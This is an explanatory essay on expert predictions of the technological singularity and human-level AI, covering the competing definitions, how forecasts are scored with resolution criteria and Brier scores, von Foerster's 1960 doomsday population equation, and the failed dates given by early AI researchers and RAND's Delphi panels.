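# Expert Predictions of the Technological Singularity and the Limits of Forecasting AI's Effects on Society

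## What a singularity prediction claims and how a forecast is scored

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Authors differ on which part of this definition is essential. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), who brought the word into wide use, considered superhuman intelligence the essential part in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought von Neumann had been talking only about ordinary progress.

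Scientists, inventors and company heads have since put dates on the singularity and on human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Many of those dates have passed. To judge whether a prediction was right, a reader has to know which event the forecaster meant and what would count as that event happening. Judging the forecaster's skill also requires a little arithmetic.

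### Three meanings of "singularity"

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, divides ideas about the singularity into three schools: intelligence explosion, accelerating change and event horizon. The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims, including the one that yields precise dates, tend to conflict.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) named the intelligence explosion and argued for it in a few sentences. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added a step that Good had left implicit. With that step, the argument runs as follows.

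1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Since it can outdo the best human design, it can design a machine better than itself.
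5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to each one after it. Intelligence climbs from machine to machine and leaves people far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

This argument establishes only what each machine could do. Somebody still has to build the first one, and each machine then has to use its ability. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as things that might stop it. His own version of the argument moves from AI as intelligent as an average human, to AI more intelligent than any human, to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each further step, but he gives no date that could be checked.

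The improvements also have to stay large. If one machine is 10% better than its maker, the next 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on, the series ends less than a quarter above where it began. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) examines this requirement in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Exponential growth with a doubling every two years takes twenty years to produce a thousandfold gain. That is too slow to count as an explosion, so the most common models assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad replies that research usually gets harder as it proceeds. For example, the American drug regulator approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and less than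 one in the 2000s.

Those drug figures come from human researchers, however, and Good's machines would add to the supply of researchers as they improved. We don't yet know whether that supply would grow fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, and the answer may depend on how much of the work machines take over. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs expanded chip production as well. Training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory, so the three would proceed at very different speeds.

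Chalmers distinguishes all this from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers every two years, and that human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, but perhaps not a very large gain in speed. Machines could get faster in this way without becoming more intelligent, and the reverse is also possible.

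Accelerating change is a broader claim. It holds that technology helps people make more technology, so progress speeds up. The strong version adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. In Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near*, the growth rates stay finite but become so extreme that they appear to "rupture the fabric of human history". But an exponential curve has no special point, and where it seems to bend upward depends on the scale of the graph. To get a date for the singularity from the curve, a forecaster has to choose an event to mark it, usually the arrival of human-level AI.

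Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a horizon, a point where "our models must be discarded". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that the term is borrowed from mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics, where it means a place where the rules profoundly change. Nothing has to become infinite there. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of the horizon idea with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. The example also shows a limit of the idea, since a spectator who could not guess a single move could still have predicted that Deep Blue would beat nearly everyone.

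Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Believers in accelerating change treat Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years, as their best evidence. Thorstad cites the same trend against an intelligence explosion, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings continued only because companies added labour and capital. Both readings are fair, since progress can stay steady while the underlying problem keeps getting harder. Yudkowsky points out that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to describe the year 2099 contradicts both the horizon, which rules out such descriptions, and the explosion, which would push progress above the trend. A run of bad forecasts is also no sign that the horizon is near, because people forecast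 badly in quiet times too.

The confusion persists. In 2026, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had declared that the singularity was here, the cognitive scientist Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that neither had defined it. He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, the merging of people with machines, the inability to foresee the future, and Good's machine, and concluded that none had been met. His conclusions are disputable, especially the one about control, where he argues that people could still switch the systems off. But anyone checking a singularity claim has to test each definition separately, as he did.

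### Four things a forecast can be about

Forecasts about AI also differ in what they predict. One person might predict that by a certain year a program will match a professional translator in a test of translating contracts, which is a forecast of capability. Others might predict that law firms will be able to buy such a program, that half of them will use it, or that translators' wages will fall. The program could match the translator years before it goes on sale, and it could be on sale for years before it is widely used. Economists call this spread in use diffusion. Wages could then rise or fall, since cheaper translation may lead firms to translate more.

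The time between these events is not fixed, so a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the next. Authors still often switch between them, for instance from "machines will be able to do this work" to "people will lose this work".

Even a forecast of capability alone needs a precise definition of that capability. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed forecasts of advanced AI in 2016, offered an unusually exact definition of human-level AI. The machine must be able to perform at least as well as the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the official US list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. For a worker paid $50,000 a year, that limit is $500 million, so a machine could meet the definition without any employer wanting to use it. For forecasts about the job market, Muehlhauser suggested 70% of occupations, twelve months of training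 and a cost no higher than a human's. To assess the danger of losing control of AI, he would consider only selected occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and require the machine to match the 90th percentile of people in those jobs after at most one month of training, regardless of cost.

Those tests could be met decades apart, and few of the forecasts he reviewed included a test that exact. Two experts who name different years may therefore have different machines in mind.

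### Resolution criteria

A resolution criterion is the stated test by which people will later judge a forecast true or false. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy reviewed long-range forecasts, made ten or more years ahead, and found that many had no usable criterion. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be checked against the statistics. Readers could disagree about whether a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 came true, because it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else.

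A precise prediction can still be hard to score. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000. Researchers who later tried to check this had to decide what counted as a city, and then found population figures for other years but not for 2000.

When there is no clean way to measure an outcome, forecasters can name judges in advance. For example, two men bet on whether certain companies would produce convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. They agreed to settle the bet themselves and, if they disagreed, to accept the majority vote of three named physicists. Naming judges makes a vague question decidable, but it also makes the forecast partly a prediction of what the judges will think.

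### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A resolution criterion settles one forecast. Judging the forecaster takes many forecasts, with probabilities attached.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them occur. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who gives heads a 50% probability on every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated but has no discrimination.

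The Brier score reflects both. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. Then average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and six happen. Each event that happened adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each that did not adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, for an average of 0.33. The forecaster was so overconfident that someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have done better, with a score of 0.25. Someone who said 60% each time would have scored 0.24.

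In this example, the score is exactly 0.24 plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The 0.24 reflects how mixed the outcomes were.

| Probabilities given to the ten events | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four happen), 40% for five (two happen) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

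The forecaster in the bottom row scores better because they distinguish likelier events from less likely ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known studies of expert forecasts, reports this skill, called discrimination, separately from calibration. On his calibration scale, 0.01 means that forecast probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and 0.04 means about 20.

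Ten events is a small sample, so luck affects the result. Still, if the events are independent, a forecaster whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time will see six or fewer out of ten happen in only about one set in eighty. Forecasts about AI are seldom independent. Predictions that machines will drive taxis, run wards and teach classes by the same year can all fail for the same reason, in which case ten misses provide little more information than one.

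A score should also be compared with a baseline, which is a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Without one, a forecaster can get an excellent score just by answering easy questions. Weather forecasters may score better than people who forecast rare disasters because weather is easier to predict, with far more data available. Tetlock's questions had a fixed set of possible answers that covered every outcome, so he could calculate that a "dart-throwing chimp" would be right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts can rarely be compared with a baseline.

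### Single dates and open dates

Many singularity predictions give a year but no probability. Suppose an author predicted that human-level AI, under some stated definition, would exist by 2020, and it did not. The prediction was wrong, but that doesn't show the author was badly calibrated, because nobody knows whether they were 55% or 99% confident. Good called his own date, the end of the twentieth century, "more probable than not", which covers any probability above 50%. Even an explicit 90% would not settle the matter, since a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts fail one time in ten. Only a series of forecasts can show a habit of overconfidence, and most people who predicted a singularity date have left only one or two.

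A forecast whose date lies in the future is still open, however unlikely the event looks today. This applies to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 as much as to dates at the end of the century. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one half. The arrival of human-level AI at any time before 2040 would prove his first expectation wrong, but it can be confirmed only in 2040. The 2100 forecast can succeed early but can fail only at the end of the century. A 2026 tally of settled forecasts will therefore include cautious forecasts that failed early and bold ones that succeeded early, but omit similar forecasts that will eventually have the opposite result, because they are still undecided.

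## 1960: an equation that put infinite population on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population and followed it to a singularity, the date on which the number of people becomes infinite. That date has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive according to 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*. The paper was about population, but it used the same hyperbolic growth as the common models of an intelligence explosion, and later writers applied its mathematics to technology and AI.

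Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" it and was using the equation to draw attention to a real danger. The paper's subtitle made the result conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the physicist Yakovenko points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). The paper closed by proposing a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

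The historian MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's archive but found the intent hard to determine. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character. An early plan said humanity would "choke" to death, but the authors changed the wording to "be squeezed". *Science* later sent him a letter that he mistook for an attack. He wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke and had to revise his reply.

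### How growth can reach infinity on a date

In exponential growth, each person adds the same number of people per year whatever the size of the population *N*:

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*

A population growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. It becomes enormous but remains finite on every date.

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people might be an exception, because they communicate and can work together against natural hazards, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let growth per head rise with population:

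d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*c*), with *c* greater than zero

Dividing both sides by *N*^(1+*c*) and integrating gives

1/*N*^*c* = *ca*(*t*₀ − *t*)

where *t*₀ is a date that depends on the starting population. Take the simplest case, *c* = 1. One divided by the population then falls along a straight line as time passes. A falling straight line has to reach zero, and at that moment, *t*₀, the population is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call *t*₀ a finite-time singularity, or pole. Any *c* above zero produces one, however small.

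With *c* = 1, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the pole. It is 1% a century before the pole and 10% a decade before it. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit before the pole, as in Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that fitted them best:

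*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent, 1/*c*, was very close to 1, so *c* was too. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

### How long the curve held

The table compares the equation's mid-year values with the actual population. The actual populations are rounded UN estimates, except the 2023 figure, which Yakovenko took from the World Bank.

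| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth rate in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 3.6% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 29% |

For three decades the world had more people than the equation predicted. MacEachern judges that the equation was more accurate than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026). SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says population began to fall behind the equation around 1993, which agrees with the equation's own values. The equation's later values are too high even allowing for the margin of error on the date. If the date of infinite population moves to the late end of that margin, with the other constants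 unchanged, the equation still gives over 15 billion people in 2020.

Other writers date the break anywhere from the early 1960s to 2000, partly because they look at different quantities. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. The equation required a rate of only 1.7% in 1968, but 3% by 1993. A population that has been growing faster than such a curve requires can stay above it for many years after growth begins to slow. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists his 1987 *Science* article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, although the growth rate had been below its peak for almost twenty years.

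According to the same list, *Science* printed two batches of letters about the original paper in 1961, in which mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". One objection was that a pregnancy takes nine months, so no human population can double in a week. The authors defended their calculations and published a further reply in 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

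A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. As a projection, the doomsday paper cannot be wrong, because infinity does follow from its equation, but it then gives no information about the real 2026. Its authors also made forecasts. They wrote that the date was now predictable to within about ten years, and that technology would, with considerable confidence, keep pace with population for at least three more generations. It is therefore fair to score the growth they predicted on the way to infinity, and population did not follow that path.

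### Why population left the curve

A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, faults the model for leaving out finite resources. Finite resources meant the curve had to fail somewhere short of infinity, but they don't explain why it failed at about five and a half billion people. If food or space had run out, deaths would have risen. Instead, births fell, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

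A better explanation is that the effect of progress on population changed. According to Último Segundo, the demographer Dean Spears attributes the boom mostly to falling mortality, especially among children. Falling mortality adds people quickly, but only until most children survive. Parents then began to have fewer children than they could afford to raise. For most of history, better technology had meant more food and so more people, who produced more technology. That loop broke once families stopped having more children as their incomes rose. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster's picture had been right but was just then ceasing to be, and that nobody at the time knew growth was near its peak.

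In "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that Britain had already left its own hyperbolic path by about 1850 to 1900, for the same reason. This did not show in world totals because most of the world had not yet made the change.

Some people credit the warning itself for the fall in births. On 13 November 2026, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, in *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), reproduced a social-media post that described the paper as a forecast that "helped prove itself wrong", since halving the birth rate was both the paper's remedy and roughly what happened. To support this, someone would have to trace the paper's influence to particular governments or family-planning programmes, and then show that births fell faster there than in similar countries without them. The known evidence shows only that people noticed the paper.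 Textbooks cited the equation, a witness from the chemical industry brought it before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963, and it came up in an abortion case at the US Supreme Court in 1971. Other works also warned about population growth, including Paul Ehrlich's far more influential *The Population Bomb* of 1968, and British births had fallen decades before the equation was published. The paper may have had a small effect, but the decline can be explained without it.

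### From people to machines

Alexander's interest is in the economy. He argues that for thousands of years the time in which world output doubled had been shrinking towards zero, with the zero point somewhere near the early 21st century, and that this stopped around 1960. His explanation is von Foerster's loop. Inventions come from people, so when population stopped accelerating, invention did too. Machines had replaced muscle, but "tractors can't invent things". (His claim that population left the curve in 1961 is too early by three decades if one counts heads.)

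On this account, AI could repair the loop. Money would buy computers, the computers would do research, and the research would produce more money. This could work even if the machines were not much smarter than people, as long as they could do research and their numbers grew with spending. Alexander calls the essay very speculative, credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and expects that some other bottleneck would eventually appear. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, similarly holds that growth theory and the fall in birth rates can together explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per head in the leading economies over the last 150 years.

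Roodman put the idea into a statistical model. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and included random variation to allow for plagues and wars. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69.

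Such probabilities can mean little. The last one assumes that the form of the model is correct, as Roodman says in a note, and his own checks give reasons to doubt it. When he fitted the model only to earlier data and used it to predict the next value, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the predicted range or above it. The four values since 1990 were all low. The model can also be tested well before 2047. Its fitted line has world output rising from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of about 11% a year, compared with under 4% from 2000 to 2019.

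Roodman does not believe the infinity will happen either. He takes it as a sign that the system is unstable, and when he added natural resources that the economy depletes, his model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. If the old pattern returns, he considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen. That conditional claim is reasonable, but his date comes from twelve thousand years of data in which people did all the inventing, not from anything known about AI.

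### Why a good fit does not confirm the pole

Von Foerster and his co-authors were impressed by how stable their date was. They calculated that Elizabeth I, with the population figures available in her time, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But Yakovenko, using newer estimates reaching back to 10,000 BCE, found that until about 1700 population followed a slower curve that reaches infinity in 3130. Growth then sped up, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and from 1700 to 2000 population followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. On these figures, a forecast fitted to the data in 1700 would have missed the later curve's date by 1,100 years.

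Even data from the modern period don't fix the year of the pole. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put it at 2052, give or take ten years. According to Yakovenko, they also tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and each year fitted the data up to 2000, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. The fit on the physics blog, with a pole around 2100, is also reasonably good. Because the year can be adjusted, the hyperbola is hard to refute. In 2010, *Hominid evolution* still found no clear departure from von Foerster's formula with a later pole, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, concluded that the data no longer supported the formula.

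There may also be no pole at all. Yakovenko's replacement for the hyperbola is

*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

Without the 32², this is the ordinary hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2030. With it, population peaks at 8.23 billion that year and then declines. The two curves differ by about 1% in 1800 and 3% in 1900, well within the 7% scatter of von Foerster's estimates. By 1960 they differ by 9%, slightly more than the scatter. So data that fit one curve well fit the other almost as well, and nearly all the evidence about whether population goes to infinity comes from the last few decades before the date.

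Von Foerster's equation may be only an approximation that works far from the date when it gives an infinite population. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the equation from a more general growth law by assuming that a quantity proportional to population is small. That assumption fails close to the date, because population is huge by then.

The same caution applies to Yakovenko's peak. His formula is symmetrical, so it predicts that population will fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062, and there are no data yet to test the decline. The UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The 2026 count of 8.3 billion is already above his maximum, although he fitted his formula to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

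## 1957–1973: the AI founders' dates and the first forecasts for institutions

On 14 November 1957, three years before von Foerster and his students published their equation, Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs. It appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include four predictions for the next ten years:

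1. "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it from competing;
2. a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

By November 1967 no computer was close to the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. No computer had proved an important new theorem by then either, and when one first did is debatable because there is no agreed test of importance. A common candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996.

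The music prediction is too vague to score because it did not specify which critics would judge the music. In the same talk, Simon mentioned that a competent judge had found a computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, so by a lenient standard the prediction might already have been met. Computer models became important in psychology, but most psychological theories never took that form.

Simon also said that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts, thinks Simon seems to have expected highly general AI within a few decades.

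### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his essays, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and in both years machines were still far from able to do most jobs.

People seldom quote the text around that sentence, where Simon applied the principle of comparative advantage. Under that principle, people keep the jobs where machines have the smallest lead, even if machines could do every job better. He expected people to keep work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some non-routine problem solving and face-to-face services. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do but roughly right about which work people would keep, although his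 reasoning did not apply in 1980, when machines could not do those jobs at all.

### Good's moving date and Minsky's generation

I. J. Good, who originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, gave at least four dates.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | a machine that designs better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
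| 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | "more probable than not" within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994, give or take ten years |

All these dates passed without such a machine. Good's 1959 range applied only if the work succeeded within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. If he had much the same machine in mind in 1970, he had moved his central date fifteen years later since 1959.

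Good based his 1962 date on an argument from evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only the last million on human forms, so Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which nobody had yet done. A machine like a baby would then cost many times more, and one like the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine and ask it to design a better one. He guessed it would cost about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way. But how long a step took evolution is a poor guide to how hard it will be for engineers.

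Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Because he said only "may", no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. In 1967 he went further and said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

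An even bolder forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up".

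There are good reasons to distrust the article. It was about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and claimed that the machine could roam the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach had never seen a demonstration and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky's account of his own views is less well supported. He recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like that before 1977. The *Life* quotation should not count as a forecast by Minsky, but his 1967 statement is undisputed, and it also failed.

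### Why success in logic and games misled

The optimists were extrapolating from a few working programs. The Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell wrote with the programmer J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Other programs of 1957 could distinguish the letter O from the letter A, design small electric motors to a customer's order, and play checkers fairly well. Simon warned his audience that such examples were "still very few".

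In the talk, as Conversable Economist quotes it, Simon called a problem ill-structured if it involved words or symbols instead of numbers, if its goal was vague, or if no practical procedure existed for solving it. The Logic Theorist worked with symbols and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of a guaranteed procedure. But its goal was clear, since a proof is either valid or not. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, one of Simon's examples, has no such test for a good answer. The program's success was therefore weak evidence that computers would soon solve problems with vague goals.

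Small problems were also a poor guide to large ones. A chess position typically allows about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 1.5 million sequences, and looking four moves ahead means examining over two trillion. Heuristics reduce these numbers, but a method that works on a small problem can still need millions of times more computing on a slightly larger one. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page includes a recollection by someone who had read about the chess program behind Simon's forecast. He wrote that he laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess.

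Much of what people do without effort, such as recognising objects, understanding speech and moving around a room, turned out to be harder for machines than chess and logic. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Many early researchers believed that solving chess would reveal the core of human thought. People find chess and logic hard, so it was natural to expect that a machine good at them would soon manage easier things.

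Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, defend the founders against the charge of carelessness. They examined the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The organisers, who included Minsky, McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The proposal was careful and well structured, and the organisers had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the proposal's forecast would have looked like the most reliable estimate available.

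Even so, the organisers could have noticed that expecting the machines of the time to think like people meant making the large assumption that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. IBM's 701, for example, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. The assumption was not obviously false in 1955, but there was no strong evidence for it. Newell later concentrated on the limits that kept his early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997).

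### Forecasts for offices, hospitals and schools

In "Management in the 1980s" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1958), Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers would take planning away from middle managers, much as industrial engineers had taken it away from factory workers. They also predicted that many middle managers would lose status and pay, and that large companies would concentrate decisions at the top. Many American companies did remove layers of middle management in the 1980s, but the country's total number of managers kept growing, and foreign competition and takeovers also drove the cuts. The article did not say how many jobs would change or how to measure concentration, so a reader can argue either that the forecast was right or that it was wrong.

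In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964), at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute, tried to make such judgments more systematic. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The method is meant to stop persuasive speakers from swaying the rest and to spare people the embarrassment of abandoning a view they have defended in public.

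Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. On the science panel, which ran for four rounds, members first named breakthroughs that the world needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. They then estimated how likely each breakthrough was to happen in each of a series of periods, and the organisers used these estimates to work out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance. In the last two rounds, members saw what the group thought, and those who disagreed gave reasons, some of which the organisers passed on to the others.

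The table shows the median year for two of the breakthroughs, with the range covering the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Breakthrough | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use and acceptance of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

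The gene forecast was very accurate. In 2000, French doctors reported the first clear success of gene therapy, in children born without a working immune system. The drug forecast moved 67 years in a few months, and whether it came true depends on whether antidepressants count as changing "personality characteristics". Closer agreement among experts does not necessarily make their forecasts more accurate, and the narrower ranges may not mean that the experts learned from one another, because the organisers also reworded questions between rounds and the panels' members changed.

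The automation panel dated 25 developments, which the report lists in order of median date. Here are eight of them.

| Place in the order | Development | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Direct links from stores to banks to check credit and record sales | Happened, and became routine with card terminals |
| 5 | Automation of office work and services displacing 25% of the work force | Cannot be judged, because "displacing" could mean unemployment or a change of job |
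| 9 | Automated looking up of legal information | Happened, with a commercial service in the US from 1973 |
| 10 | Automatic language translator with correct grammar | Happened, but not reliably until the neural-network systems of the 2010s |
| 12 | Widespread automatic decision making by management, for industrial and national planning | Too vague, since a stock-ordering program might count |
| 14 | Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Programs existed in the 1970s, but routine use came much later |
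| 18 | A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | Did not happen before the 2020s |
| 22 | Newspapers and magazines printed in the home by remote facsimile | Never became common, because people read the news on screens instead |

The study was also the source of the 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The question put to the panel was more exact than that phrase, because it defined understanding as the ability to answer printed English questions, possibly with diagrams. This makes the forecast fairly easy to score, and it was too early by more than twenty years.

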